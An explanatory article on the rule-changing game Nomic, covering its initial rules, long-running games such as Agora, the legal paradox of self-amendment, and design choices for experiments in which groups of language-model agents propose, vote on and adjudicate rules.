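# Nomic as a testbed for lawmaking by groups of language models

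## What is Nomic, and how is it played?

Nomic is a game in which changing the rules is a move. The philosopher Peter Suber invented it in 1982 as a small model of a legal system that can change its own law, and he named it after *nómos*, the Greek word for law. Players take turns proposing a new rule or a change to an old one, the group votes, and if the proposal passes, play continues under the changed rules. Players can change any rule, including those on voting and winning and even the rule that players must obey the rules. People have played Nomic in person, by email and on websites for more than forty years. Since 2025, researchers have also had groups of language models play versions of it to study how the models propose, justify and vote on rules, and whether this amounts to legal reasoning.

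Nomic's rules first appeared in June 1982, in cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's column in *Scientific American*. The game illustrates the thesis of Suber's *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), a book about whether lawmakers can use a constitution's amendment clause to amend the clause itself. The book's last appendix contains a revised set of rules, which differs in a few places from the magazine text, Suber's *Nomic* (1982).

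### The initial rules

A game starts from 29 numbered rules, called the Initial Set. Nearly all of them are about how players change rules. The first, Rule 101, obliges players to abide by all the rules then in effect. Most games leave that obligation unstated, and a German philosopher wrote to Suber that it belonged outside the game, where nobody could change it. Suber thought this missed the point, because the obligation is on the list so that players can amend it. He thought that if they did, they would deserve the consequences.

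The rules come in two tiers. Rules 101 to 116 start out immutable and Rules 201 to 213 start out mutable. Players cannot amend or repeal a rule while it is immutable, but they can change its status, which Suber calls transmutation. This requires a unanimous vote at every stage of the game (Rule 109), and the proposal must state explicitly that it transmutes the rule. Once the rule is mutable, it is as easy to amend as any other mutable rule. Since a player proposes only one change per turn, altering an immutable rule takes at least two turns and two votes. Suber modelled the tiers on the difference between a constitution and ordinary statutes, with the harder tier protecting the game's foundations from short-lived enthusiasm.

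Players cannot get around that protection by passing a mutable rule that contradicts an immutable one, because in a conflict between the tiers the immutable rule prevails and the mutable rule is entirely void (Rule 110). Between two rules of the same tier, the lower number prevails unless one of them expressly claims precedence or defers to the other (Rule 211). Proposals take numbers from 301 upward, and a rule that players amend or transmute takes the number of the proposal that changed it. Each change therefore lowers a rule's precedence within its tier.

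A turn has two parts. First, the player whose turn it is proposes one rule-change. The others debate it and suggest improvements, the proposer settles the final wording, and every player must cast exactly one vote. Then the proposer throws a die and adds the result to her score. If her proposal fails, she loses 10 points.

Under Rule 203 in the 1990 version, a proposal needs every vote for the first two complete circuits of the table. After that a simple majority is enough, unless the players have already amended the rule. Suber explains the unanimous start as a kind of social contract, in which the others cannot overrule a player until she has agreed to take that risk. The automatic switch to majority voting doesn't fit this explanation well. A player who wants to keep unanimity needs everyone else's vote to amend Rule 203 within the two circuits, so she consents to majority rule only by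 agreeing to play under these rules. The 1982 text has no automatic switch, and unanimity lasts until the players unanimously give it up.

Once a majority can carry a proposal, each player who votes against a winning proposal receives 10 points (Rule 204). This can be read as compensation for being outvoted, but it also creates a strange incentive. A throw of the die earns at most 6 points, so a player may do best when a proposal passes over her objection.

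When players disagree about what a rule means or whether a move is legal, any of them can invoke judgment, and the player who sits just before the one moving becomes the Judge (Rule 212). The Judge's decision stands unless all the other players vote to overrule it before the next turn begins, in which case the question passes to the player before the Judge. The Judge must follow the rules in effect. Where those rules don't cover the question, are inconsistent or are unclear, the Judge must first consider game-custom and the spirit of the game under the 1990 text; the 1982 text had "common morality, common logic, and the spirit of the game" instead. Earlier judgments do not bind later Judges, since requiring them to follow precedent would take a daunting amount of record-keeping, though Suber allows that Judges may develop a habit of treating like cases alike anyway.

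There are two ways to win, and the ordinary one is to reach 100 points first (Rule 208). Players score by throwing a die, which averages 3.5 points a throw, so a player would need about 29 turns even if all her proposals passed. Suber made the scoring dull deliberately because he wanted players to replace it with something they liked better. For games by mail or computer, he raised the target to 200 points and replaced the die with a formula that rewards proposals for winning more votes. The proposer subtracts 291 from the proposal's number, multiplies the result by the fraction of votes in favour, and rounds to the nearest whole number. Proposal 310 with three votes out of four would earn 19 × 0.75, or 14 points after rounding.

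The other way to win is to be the first player unable to complete a turn under the conditions in Rule 213. The rule applies if the rules change so that further play is impossible, if nobody can settle with finality whether a move is legal, or if a move looks equally legal and illegal to a Judge whom the others have not overruled. Suppose inattentive voters adopt a player's proposal: "No turn may end until the turn after it has ended. This rule takes precedence over Rule 201." The new rule takes effect at once, before she has thrown the die, so neither her turn nor any later one can end, and she declares victory. The others will object that the new rule is void because it conflicts with Rule 114, an immutable rule under which rule-changes must never become completely impermissible. She will answer that rule-changes are still permissible but have become impossible. The Judge must then decide,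 and if the Judge honestly cannot, she may win on that ground as well. According to Suber, many players choose to pursue paradoxes of this kind and ignore the points.

### Two turns of a four-player game

Ruth, Omar, Lena and Piotr sit in that order. They have finished two circuits and voted on eight proposals, none of which concerned the rules on voting, scoring or judging. The majority rule has just come into force. Ruth has 9 points, Omar −3 after an early defeat, Lena 7 and Piotr 5.

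Ruth is tired of having to vote on everything and wants to let players abstain, but Rule 105 requires every eligible voter to take part in every vote. Because Rule 105 is immutable, a new mutable rule allowing abstention would conflict with it and be void from the start. So on the ninth turn, in proposal 309, she asks only that Rule 105 become mutable. This requires a unanimous vote, and if anyone voted against it, the proposal would fail and she would lose 10 points. All four vote in favour. The old Rule 105 keeps its wording but is now a mutable rule numbered 309. Ruth then throws a 4.

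On the tenth turn, Omar takes up the idea with Proposal 310, which would amend the rule so that any voter may abstain. In the debate, Lena asks that abstainers say aloud that they are abstaining, and Omar adds this to his final wording. Ruth, Omar and Lena vote for the proposal and Piotr votes against. Three votes to one is a simple majority, so the amendment passes, and Piotr gets 10 points for voting against a proposal that passed. Omar rolls a 2.

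| Player | Before turn 9 | After turn 9 | After turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| Omar | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| Lena | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Piotr | 5 | 5 | 15 |

Piotr now leads, without having proposed anything in either turn.

The new rule causes a dispute almost immediately. On the eleventh turn, Lena proposes that players throw two dice. She and Ruth vote in favour, Omar votes against and Piotr abstains. Two is a majority of the three votes cast but only half of the four eligible voters, and Rule 203 requires a "simple majority" without specifying of what. When everyone had to vote, both readings always gave the same result. Piotr invokes judgment, and the Judge is Omar, the player before Lena. Omar rules that the proposal passed, which earns him 10 points for having voted against it. Nothing in the Initial Set disqualifies a Judge who stands to gain from the ruling. Overruling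 him would take the votes of all three other players, including Lena, who would lose 10 points if her proposal failed.

The gap in the rules arose because an amendment to one rule changed how another worked, and the person who had to resolve it had a stake in the answer. Nobody in this game broke a rule or drafted one in bad faith.

### How people have played it

The longest-running game is Agora, which people play by email. It is 33 years old and has had around 200 players, with 15 to 20 at any one time. When somebody wins, the players record the win and keep playing.

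Vlad's *Prolegomena to the Study of Early Agoran History* (1999), a player's chronicle of Agora's first year, gives a fair idea of what people do with such a game. Agora began on 30 June 1993 with seven members. The first attempt at a transmutation, four weeks later, failed by 2 votes to 10, and another failed two days after that by 6 to 7. Suber's Initial Set does not provide for vote-buying, but within three weeks of the start the players had made it possible by narrowly agreeing to allow trading in points. This decided the first game. In August a player named Oerjan gave another, Wes, 58 points to vote for one of Oerjan's proposals, which took Wes to 109 points, past the 100 needed to win. The proposal still failed, 5 to 7.

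They also abolished the two tiers of rules. By early 1995, Caruso recounts in *Recent History*, Agora had dropped immutable rules and given every rule a "Mutability Index", a number that set both how hard the rule was to change and how much precedence it had. Suber had foreseen systems with many grades of difficulty, but settled on two to keep the game easy to learn.

Long games tend to become harder to learn. Rule 209 of the Initial Set allows at most 25 mutable rules, twelve more than the game starts with, but players can amend that rule like the others. In an essay on Agora's complexity, ais523 (2009), a player who served as the game's ambassador to other games of the same kind, counted 134 rules running to 3,614 lines. The most common reason outsiders gave for staying away was that the rule set looked too long or too complicated. The 134 rules had been amended 1,108 times, about eight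 times each, and in ais523's experience amendments tend to make rules more complicated. Several rules existed only to block particular tricks that players might use to win. Rules accumulate because players are quick to patch loopholes that hurt them but have little reason to propose removing obsolete rules that do little harm.

Agora's players had repealed 1,142 of the 1,276 rules that had existed up to that point, many of them in mass repeals such as one in August 2006. According to ais523, mass repeals normally happen when the rule set has become too large for the number of people playing. Players can take part without mastering all the rules. At least one played for months without reading them, by watching the others and copying what they did.

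BlogNomic (2025), a game that has run on a website since 2003, is designed to start afresh every month or so. Each period of play, or dynasty, has its own theme and its own rules on top of a permanent core, and a new dynasty begins when a player wins. Under a core rule that four players reworked in BlogNomic's *Proposal* of July 2024, the new dynasty's leader may list old dynastic rules to keep, and the players repeal the rest. When ais523 compared BlogNomic with Agora, BlogNomic's full rule set was 313 lines long, or 626 at Agora's line width, which was about a sixth of the length of Agora's.

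### What a language model agent is

When language models play Nomic, each player is an agent, meaning a language model that a program repeatedly prompts to act, with a record of the game so far. A language model by itself only takes in text and produces more text. The surrounding program, called the simulation, turns this into play. On each turn it assembles a prompt, which typically contains the rules in force, the agent's role, the current task (such as proposing a rule or voting on one) and a transcript or summary of earlier proposals, votes and scores. The model usually retains nothing between prompts, so an agent can take into account that Piotr voted against it only if the simulation includes that vote in the text. The simulation then interprets the model's output as a move. It picks out the wording of a proposal, or a name or number that counts as a vote, and perhaps a few sentences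 of justification, and adds them to the record from which it will build the next prompt. An agent takes part only through the text it returns and the program's interpretation of that text, so it can't frown, hesitate or ask what the question means, as a person at a table can.

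## What legal problems does Nomic contain?

Suber built Nomic around self-amendment, in which lawmakers use a constitution's amendment clause to change that same clause. This is common in practice. In *Self-Application*, a chapter of his book, Suber counted 47 American states that had done it and found no court that had objected. But the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that self-amendment is logically impossible, and his argument is hard to fault on its own terms.

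### The paradox of self-amendment

Take four players in the first circuit of a game, when Rule 203 still requires unanimity. One of them proposes to amend Rule 203 so that a simple majority is enough, and all four vote in favour. It seems obvious that majority voting is now the rule. Ross would ask what makes it the rule, and the natural answer is a short argument:

1. A proposal becomes a rule if and only if every voter supports it.
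2. Every voter supported the proposal for majority voting.
3. Therefore that proposal is now a rule. That is, a proposal becomes a rule if and only if a majority supports it.

Line 3 contradicts line 1. If a later proposal gets three votes out of four, it fails under line 1 and passes under line 3. The conclusion of a valid argument must be true whenever all the premises are true, so consistent premises can never validly lead to a conclusion that contradicts one of them. If a new rule is law only when it follows validly from existing law, then the players have not adopted majority voting, even though they all voted for it.

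The contradiction depends on the words "only if" in line 1. If line 1 made unanimous support sufficient but not necessary, it would be compatible with a rule under which a majority is also sufficient. The contradiction also requires a change in the substance of Rule 203, so players could renumber the rule, or reword it without changing its meaning, and cause no contradiction.

Ross's own example was Article 88 of the Danish constitution, which requires an amendment to pass in parliament, pass again after a general election, and then win a referendum. He made the argument in a 1958 book and developed it in the journal *Mind* in 1969. *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law* (Ratti, 2019) restates it in the same three lines: the constitution can be amended only by one process, lawmakers use that process to adopt a different one, and therefore the constitution can be amended only by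 the new process.

Ross thought the Danes could replace Article 88, but that the authority for a new amendment clause had to come from an unwritten rule that ranked above the constitution and that nobody could change. Under that rule, roughly, people must obey the authority that the clause sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. In the game, an unwritten rule would require players to follow Rule 203 until a vote under Rule 203 replaced it. Players would get majority voting without Rule 203 having amended itself.

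Rule 101 is close to such a rule because it obliges players to obey the rules in their current form. But players can amend Rule 101, so on Ross's view it would need a further rule above it. The German philosopher who wanted Rule 101 kept outside the game was in effect asking for Ross's solution. Suber, in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, objects that the only reason to believe in Ross's unwritten rule is that his argument needs one. That need might be a reason to make such a law, but it isn't evidence that the law exists.

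Ross's second argument was that a clause that refers to itself has no meaning. To find out what "this sentence is false" is about, one has to replace the words "this sentence" with the sentence itself, but the result contains those words again, so the process never ends. The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered that a clause can safely refer to itself if it also refers to other things, as a clause protecting a whole section of a constitution does. Ross then narrowed his claim until it no longer applied to amendment clauses. According to Ratti, philosophers have now almost entirely rejected it.

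It can also be unclear whether an amendment clause applies to itself. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) points out that the text of Article 88 leaves this open. Nomic's Rule 115 settles it by expressly permitting changes that amend or repeal their own authority. That makes self-amendment legal in the game, but it would not have satisfied Ross, because a contradictory rule is still contradictory even if players are permitted to adopt it. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, Suber (1990) calls the belief that permission removes the contradiction the authorization fallacy.

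### Hart's reply: the rules apply at different times

Hart answered the main argument in a 1964 essay, "Self-Referring Laws", using the amendment clause of the US constitution. He wrote that the old and new versions of the clause apply to different periods, so people follow the old procedure until they replace it and the new one after that. In the game, every vote up to and including the vote on majority voting must be unanimous, and a majority is enough from then on. The proposal with three votes out of four comes later, so it passes. The Initial Set fits this reading well, since a change takes effect when the vote on it is complete (Rule 205) and cannot apply retroactively (Rule 107).

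Ross had two answers, which Suber sets out and largely endorses in *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox*. The first is that applying the rules at different times removes only the legal contradiction, since nobody has to obey both at once. The rules are still logically inconsistent, which makes the argument from one to the other invalid. The second is that a conclusion stands only as long as its premises do, so once the unanimity rule is gone, it can't be what makes majority voting valid. The legal philosopher John Finnis coined the term "transtemporal validation" for the idea that a law can remain valid after the law that authorised it is gone, which Ross thought was impossible.

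The point about logical contradiction looks weak once the premises include dates. "Unanimity until we change this rule" and "a majority afterwards" don't contradict each other. Ross considered such wording and insisted it made no difference, but Suber concedes that a formal logic that includes time would probably remove the contradiction.

Ross's point that a law cannot outlive its source is harder to answer if one agrees with him that legal validity works like proof. But it would have odd results in Nomic. Every rule adopted in the first two circuits owes its status to the unanimity requirement. Those rules stay in force when Rule 203 switches to majority voting, and a player would be unlikely to argue that they have lapsed. Some laws do lapse with their source. A court, for example, usually ceases to exist when the legislature repeals the statute that created it. Whether a law survives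 therefore seems to depend on the legal system rather than on logic.

The legal theorist Eugenio Bulygin gave a more precise version of Hart's reply. He argued that "the constitution" means different things in the old and new clauses, because the amendment has produced a different constitution. Ratti objects that this assumes the new clause has replaced the old one. Replacement requires either a principle that later law prevails or explicit words of repeal.

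Suppose a player proposes majority voting as a new rule, numbered 303, and leaves Rule 203, which requires unanimity, unchanged. Both rules would be mutable, and under Rule 211 the lower number prevails, so rule changes would still need a unanimous vote even if every player had voted for Rule 303. Legal systems normally prefer the later of two laws of equal rank, but Nomic prefers the earlier one unless the newer rule claims precedence. To get majority voting, the player must amend Rule 203 or write that claim into the new rule.

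### Inference or acceptance

Suber thinks Hart had a better answer in his own book, *The Concept of Law* (1961), but didn't use it. Ross assumed what Suber calls the inference model, in which a new law is valid only if it can be deduced from earlier law. In the acceptance model, which Suber takes from Hart, law ultimately has authority because officials and the people it governs treat it as law. Under this model, majority voting is the rule because the players voted for it, count votes by it and go along with the result when they lose. A contradiction in how they adopted the rule would not invalidate it.

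The acceptance model, unlike the inference model, can explain how a legal system begins. If every valid law has to follow from earlier valid law, the chain of earlier laws never ends. Nomic has the same problem. Rule 101 puts the Initial Set into effect at the start of a game, but Rule 101 is itself part of the Initial Set. The game really starts when people agree to play by those rules. Suber thinks acceptance suits games particularly well for this reason, though he grants that a game with a few explicit rules fits the inference model better than a legal system does.

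Suber admits that his acceptance model blurs the difference between what is legally valid and what people in fact put up with. Suppose a proposal gets three votes out of four while unanimity is still required, but everybody forgets the requirement and plays on for an hour as if the proposal had passed. Under the inference model it never became a rule, but under the acceptance model it may have, and a player who discovers the mistake can complain only for as long as the others are willing to care.

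He also describes a procedural model, in which a rule is valid if people followed a valid procedure to make it, even if contradictions result. This seems to give the answer most players would want in both cases: the unanimous vote changed Rule 203, and the forgotten three-to-one vote changed nothing. The model doesn't explain where the first procedure got its validity, so players have to accept that procedure at the start.

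### Entrenchment

A provision entrenches a rule when it makes the rule harder or impossible to change. Suber's *Omnipotence and Immutability* distinguishes incomplete entrenchment, which requires a special procedure for changing the rule, from complete entrenchment, which forbids changing it. Entrenchment is not much use if lawmakers can repeal the protective clause by the ordinary procedure and then change the rule, so drafters often make the clause protect itself too.

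Rule 109 of Nomic entrenches itself. It requires a unanimous vote to make an immutable rule mutable, and it is itself immutable. If three of four players want to change it after majority voting has begun, they still need the fourth player's vote. An entrenching rule can therefore restrict its own repeal, at least while the players respect it.

Courts have upheld real clauses of the same kind. The constitution of New South Wales required a referendum to abolish the upper house of its parliament or to remove that requirement. In *Trethowan* (1931), the courts blocked parliament's attempt to abolish the house without a referendum. In *Harris v. Dönges* (1952), South Africa's highest court stopped parliament from repealing protections against racial discrimination by simple majority, because the constitution required two-thirds of both houses sitting together. The government later obtained the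 two-thirds majority by packing parliament.

A Nomic majority might try something similar. Rule 109 requires unanimity among the eligible voters, but nothing in the Initial Set plainly stops three players from adopting a rule that removes the fourth from the game.

Rule 109 requires a unanimous vote to make an immutable rule mutable, but making a mutable rule immutable takes only the ordinary vote. Once majority voting applies in a four-player game, three players can adopt a rule over the fourth's objection and make it immutable on the next turn. Any single player can then block its repeal. Hart thought that a parliament that cannot permanently bind its successors might still make repeal difficult for them. Suber asks how difficult repeal can become before it is effectively prohibited, and knows of no case that has tested this.

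One legal problem in Nomic is whether players can make a rule that nobody can ever change. Rule 104 is an obstacle because it requires that any properly proposed change with enough votes be adopted, and as an immutable rule it overrides a new mutable one. But players could first make Rule 104 mutable and then amend it. They could do the same to Rule 114, which guarantees that some rule-changes will always be permissible, and then try to abolish rule-changing itself. Suber leaves it to players to find out whether either plan can succeed. His acceptance theory implies that neither is certain to succeed, since later players may decide that they are not bound. Under the inference model, by contrast, a clause in the original constitution that forbids its own amendment is permanent.

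### Conflicts, unclear rules and judges

Rule 110 makes a mutable rule void if it conflicts with an immutable one, but doesn't define a conflict. Suber describes two tests that might apply. Under the first test, rules conflict when one permits what the other forbids. Under the second, they conflict only when nobody could obey both. For example, players might adopt a mutable rule that allows abstention while the immutable Rule 105 still requires everyone to vote. These rules conflict under the first test, but not under the second, because a player can obey both by always voting. The second test would leave one rule in force that allows abstention and another that forbids it, which is a good reason to prefer the first.

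Even when the test for a conflict between rules is settled, Rule 110 leaves two problems. It makes a mutable rule that conflicts with an immutable one "entirely void", so one bad sentence appears to void a long rule with nothing else wrong with it. The Initial Set also doesn't specify whether the void rule revives if the players later repeal the immutable one.

Rule 116 fills some gaps by permitting whatever no rule prohibits or regulates. The exception is changing the rules, which players may do only if some rule permits it "explicitly or implicitly", and people often disagree about how much a rule implies. Other terms are deliberately vague, such as the "reasonable time" players must have to debate and the spirit of the game, which a Judge may have to consult.

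Whoever settles such questions helps make the rules. In *Amendment by Interpretation*, Suber quotes Bishop Hoadly's remark that whoever has absolute authority to interpret the law is the true lawgiver. Suber adds that interpretation can also amend a law, for example by finding an exception that the text doesn't contain. A Nomic Judge's authority isn't absolute, but she decides even questions about her own legitimacy and jurisdiction. Only a unanimous vote of the other players can overrule her, so one ally is enough to protect a bad ruling. The rules require her to follow them, but they don't require the others to vote on whether she did, so a wrong ruling can still be binding. Hart observed that courts sometimes decide fundamental questions without clear authority, and that their authority to do so is accepted afterwards.

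Some questions may have no good answer. Suber retells the Greek story of Euathlus, who took lessons in argument from Protagoras and agreed to pay when he won his first case. He took no cases, so Protagoras sued him. If Euathlus lost, he would owe the fee under the judgment but not under the contract, and if he won, he would owe it under the contract but not under the judgment. The court is said to have adjourned for a hundred years. In Nomic, a puzzle like this can win the game under Rule 213, if the Judge really cannot decide it. A player cannot win merely by amending Rule 203 and citing Ross, because Rule 115 makes that move legal. Legal systems don't usually have a rule like 213, and Suber argues that the people in them deal with paradoxes all the time, mostly without noticing.

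### Five abilities

These problems call on at least five separate abilities:

1. Applying a rule to facts, such as working out who gains or loses points after a vote.
2. Judging whether a change is valid, such as seeing that nobody can amend Rule 105 until the players have made it mutable.
3. Resolving conflicts between rules, such as seeing that a new Rule 303 on majority voting would lose to Rule 203.
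4. Interpreting unclear text, such as deciding what a "simple majority" is a majority of when somebody abstains.
5. Foreseeing what a new rule will do, such as noticing before the vote that abstentions will make "simple majority" ambiguous.

A player can have some of these abilities without the others. In the game between Ruth, Omar, Lena and Piotr, everyone scored correctly and Ruth took the valid two-turn route to changing Rule 105, but nobody foresaw the dispute that followed. The abilities also differ in how easily an observer can check them. An observer can check scores and most questions of validity against the text. An unclear term may have several defensible readings, and the players have to keep playing to find out whether somebody foresaw a rule's effects. Persuading people to vote for a proposal is a separate skill, and a player might be good at it but bad at all five of these.

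### What the game leaves out

Suber presents Nomic as a model of how law amends itself and says the model may "leave the rest out". Its two ranks of rules represent a legal system that, in the United States, also includes regulations, treaties, executive orders, court decisions and rules of evidence. The game starts without the unwritten principles that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin found in every legal system, although customs may develop during play. Precedent is optional. Nearly all the rules are explicit and have one definitive text.

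People also choose to play Nomic and can forfeit at any time, whereas nobody can opt out of criminal or tax law. Players can decide together how fast their rules should change, which Suber thinks citizens can do only in part. The Initial Set is nearly all about lawmaking, so players who add no rules on other subjects will spend the whole game on procedure.

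## How can Nomic be turned into an experiment with language models?

Suber wrote Nomic for people, who could settle among themselves anything the rules left open. A researcher who replaces the people with agents has to settle much of this in advance, in the program that prompts them. The program has to specify which rules the agents can change, whether adopted rules take effect, who interprets them, what earns points, how many votes a proposal needs, what each agent sees, and how many agents play. Each of these choices affects what the researcher can conclude from the results.

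### The designer's choices

Letting agents change every rule keeps the game closest to Suber's but makes games hard to compare. One group may switch to majority voting on its third turn while another keeps unanimity to the end, and the number of rules they adopt then reflects the difference in procedure as well as the agents' behaviour. Peter Romero's study of model size, which PulseAugur's *LLM societies show mid-scale optimum for collective adaptation* summarises, lets the agents amend the rules of play despite this difficulty. In Hota and Jokinen's *NomicLaw* (2025), agents instead write rules for a vignette, a short invented case that poses a legal dilemma, and the procedure for proposing and voting stays fixed. Sessions are therefore easy to compare, but no agent can amend the amendment rule, so the problem that Suber built Nomic around never comes up.

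If adopted rules have no effect, an agent can support a heavy tax on itself without losing anything, so its vote shows only which proposal it prefers in theory. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) instead uses GovSim-SelfGovern, a simulated fishery in which adopted rules run as code and can remove agents from the group. When rules take effect, a researcher can check whether the agents foresaw the consequences. But one badly drafted rule early in a game can affect every later turn, so those turns are not independent evidence.

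Rewards can produce behaviour that looks like a trait of the model. Suber's Rule 204 gives points to players who vote against a winning proposal, so an agent that opposes a sensible rule may only be following the incentives. NomicLaw gives 10 points for a winning proposal, but if all the agents vote for themselves, each gets 5. Five agents therefore get 25 points in total when they deadlock in this way, and 10 when one of them wins. Anyone who finds these agents voting for themselves would have to rule out the scoring as the cause before calling the models selfish.

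The voting threshold changes how many rules pass even if the agents' opinions stay the same. Suppose each of five agents votes for 80% of proposals, independently of the others. Then 94% of proposals pass under a simple majority, but only 33% pass if the vote must be unanimous. With ten agents, the figure for unanimity falls to 11%. A group that adopts few rules may therefore be no more divided than one that adopts many. Who can vote also matters. In *Law in Silico*, a simulation with separate institutions for making, applying and enforcing law, specialised legislators write the rules. Rehm points out that the agents who live under those rules don't ratify them.

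Agents know only what the record contains, so its length limits what they can do. An agent can't retaliate for a vote ten rounds ago if the record covers only the last five. NomicLaw shows its agents every earlier proposal, justification, vote and score in the run. Other experiments show much less. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes one by Ashery and colleagues in which agents from a population of 24 played in pairs. Each agent picked one of ten names, and the pair gained points if the names matched. The agents saw only their own last five interactions, and their instructions did not mention a population, but the whole population still converged on one name. Votes also depend on what the ballot shows. In Rehm's fishery, a law that removes a member passes far more often when the preview doesn't name anyone.

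The number of players matters most obviously when there are few of them. With two players, a majority vote has to be unanimous, and Suber suggested adding a "robot" that votes by throwing a die. But larger groups can also behave differently from small ones. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used a similar matching game with two words to choose from. They found that interaction could overturn the preference a model showed on its own, and that the group's preference grew stronger as the group grew. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. *In Search of Machine Normativity* reports that this size ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Choosing a word is much simpler than debating a law, but the finding is a good reason not to assume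 that fifty agents would legislate as five do.

### Why adjudication is the hardest choice

A chess program can check every move against rules that never change, but Suber observes that Nomic, unlike most games, has no infallible procedure for deciding whether a move is legal. Players still have good reason to want a program to record the state of the game. Nomsu's *The Game of Nomic* describes a month-long game that grew from 12 rules to more than 80, by which time keeping track of the scores and even of whose turn it was had become a chore.

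Suber warned players who wanted a program to do this work that it would have to be as easy to modify as the rules, or changing it would slow the game down. If the players stop throwing a die and award points by vote instead, a program that still adds up dice throws is wrong, and somebody has to rewrite it before the next turn. A simulation may run hundreds of games with nobody there to do that.

Bookkeeping also involves interpretation, a difficulty that constant rewriting would not remove. Suber's examples of bookkeeping are renumbering rules, computing scores and working out who plays next. Code often has to be more precise than the rule it carries out, and a programmer who simply picks a reading takes over the Judge's power. In the game where Piotr abstained, a program that counted only the votes cast would have passed Lena's proposal, and the players might never have realised that "simple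 majority" was ambiguous.

Suber thought the Judge should have the last word, even over a program. A simulation without human players has no human Judge, so designers have left the rules as text that nobody enforces, required agents to write rules as code, or had a separate model interpret and apply the rulebook.

Suppose the players in a three-player game adopt a tax: "At the end of each turn, the leading player pays 5 points to the player in last place." A few turns later, Ruth and Omar are tied at 20 points and Lena has 6. If both leaders pay, they drop to 15 each and Lena takes the lead with 16. If they split the payment, they have 17.5 each and Lena has 11. If nobody pays, because there is no single leading player, the scores stay the same. At a table, the players would argue about how to apply the rule, and the Judge would choose.

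### Rules kept as text

A simulation like NomicLaw would record the text of the tax but wouldn't change the scores. Ruth and Omar would keep their 20 points, and nobody would have to decide what "the leading player" means. An agent might notice the gap in the rule during the debate, or a researcher might notice it in the transcript, but the game would continue the same way if nobody did.

This arrangement allows any rule that an agent can put into words, however vague or strange, and no adjudicator can distort the results. It suits research on how agents argue for rules and choose between them. It can't show whether the rules would work, and an agent has no practical reason to prefer a carefully drafted tax to a careless one that sounds better.

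The text of a rule can affect what agents do even when no program enforces it. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents propose norms in ordinary language and vote on them. The simulation then adds the adopted norm to the prompts that guide the agents' later decisions, including whom to punish. If such a simulation let players transfer points, Ruth and Omar would each have to decide whether the tax applied to them, and they might reach different answers. Lena might then punish one of them for not paying. Each agent would resolve the ambiguity through its own actions, and the researcher would have to measure compliance.

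### Rules written as code

Nomyx is a version of Nomic for human players in which every rule is a piece of code. Corentin Dupont, who wrote it, believed it was the first complete computer implementation of the game. Dupont (2013) explains in *Nomyx 0.2 beta, the game where you can change the rules* that players write rules in a subset of the programming language Haskell, and the computer carries them out. A game might start with a unanimity requirement and a rule that a player wins with five accepted proposals, and players can change both. Because the rules are the program, Nomyx meets Suber's demand that the program be as easy to modify as the rules.

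Nomyx comes with a file of example rules that players can copy. Some create a bank account for each player, pay everyone a daily income or declare a winner at a certain balance. Others install a king who alone decides on new rules. A player could write the tax by taking the code for accounts and adding instructions to find the highest balance, subtract 5 from it and add 5 to the lowest.

The code has to produce some result when Ruth and Omar tie. A common way of finding the largest entry in a list returns only one entry even if two are equal, so only one of them would pay, and which one would depend on the order in which the program stores the players. The player who wrote the code has therefore resolved the ambiguity, possibly without noticing it. The other players have agreed to this interpretation by voting for the code, though they may have read only its title.

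Testing the code before the vote might not reveal the problem. Rehm's simulation, in which agents write laws as Python code, runs each proposal on a copy of the current state and gives the voters a summary of the effects. If Ruth were alone in the lead, the summary would show her losing 5 points but not what would happen in a tie.

A computer also executes mistakes in the code exactly as written. One of the Nomyx examples lets a player send money to another without checking whether the sender has any, an omission meant to keep the example simple, according to a comment in the code. It also accepts negative amounts, so a player who "sends" −10 ecus, the currency in the examples, gains 10 at the recipient's expense. A human Judge would probably call that theft, but the program processes it as an ordinary transfer.

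Some questions of validity are easier to handle in code. In Nomyx, active rules can inspect each new proposal, and one example rule rejects any proposal that would delete a protected rule. But many rules don't fit into code. When Dupont (2010) first suggested the project on a mailing list, another programmer, Brent Yorgey, objected that any such system would restrict what players could propose, and that much of the fun of Nomic lay in rules nobody had anticipated. He asked how Dupont would encode "Players must stand when proposing new rules." Dupont conceded that only a subset of Nomic could be coded, but said the program could poll the other players on whether the proposer had stood, and accept the proposal if a large majority said yes. The players would then still be judging whether the rule was followed, and the program would only count their answers.

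Players can change the coded rules, but they can't vote to change the language the rules are written in or the software that runs them. Rehm's agents have no power over the validator, which rejects laws that break certain limits, such as a law that creates money from nothing. The tax would satisfy the limit on creating money because Lena receives what the leader pays. The designer has in effect supplied the unchangeable highest rule that Ross thought a legal system needed.

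### A model as judge

A language model can read wording such as "Players must stand" or "the leading player", so if one serves as judge, players can write rules in ordinary prose and still have them take effect. The model resolves any ambiguity when it applies the rule. If Ruth and Omar are tied for the lead, it might decide that both should pay. It might decide differently the next time, unless the record includes its earlier ruling or the players amend the rule.

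Softmax, an independent research lab, set up a Nomic league on this plan in 2026. Its players are AI policies, which are complete game-playing programs that people build and submit. According to *Nomic Fable*, the league's public page, three policies take turns proposing rule changes. After a debate, a proposal passes if a majority votes for it, and a judge model enacts it. Every turn, the judge also carries out the entire rulebook and updates a record of the game's state. The record is a set of named values, some shared by all players and some belonging to one player, so the judge can store a debt or a title that players have just invented without anyone having to write new software.

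The starting rules leave much to luck. A player whose proposal passes rolls a six-sided die for points, 3.5 on average, but each turn a random player also receives the roll of a twelve-sided die, 6.5 on average. Softmax describes the default game as a lottery and says that what to do about it is "the founding political question". A player wins by reaching 40 points, a threshold the players can amend, or by having the most points when the game ends. League games end after 10 to 15 turns, but Softmax doesn't disclose the exact number. If every proposal passed under the starting rules, the players would receive an average total of 120 points over 12 turns, or 40 each, so the threshold is within reach. The players can't be sure which turn is the last, so they can't safely save a betrayal for it.

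The tax would be a natural proposal in this league, since the two trailing players have enough votes to pass it. But suppose Ruth has 36 points and receives a windfall of 7. Her 43 points are enough to win, but after paying the tax she would have only 38. The rule requires her to pay "at the end of each turn" and doesn't specify whether that comes before or after the check for a winner. She wins only if the judge checks for a winner before applying the tax.

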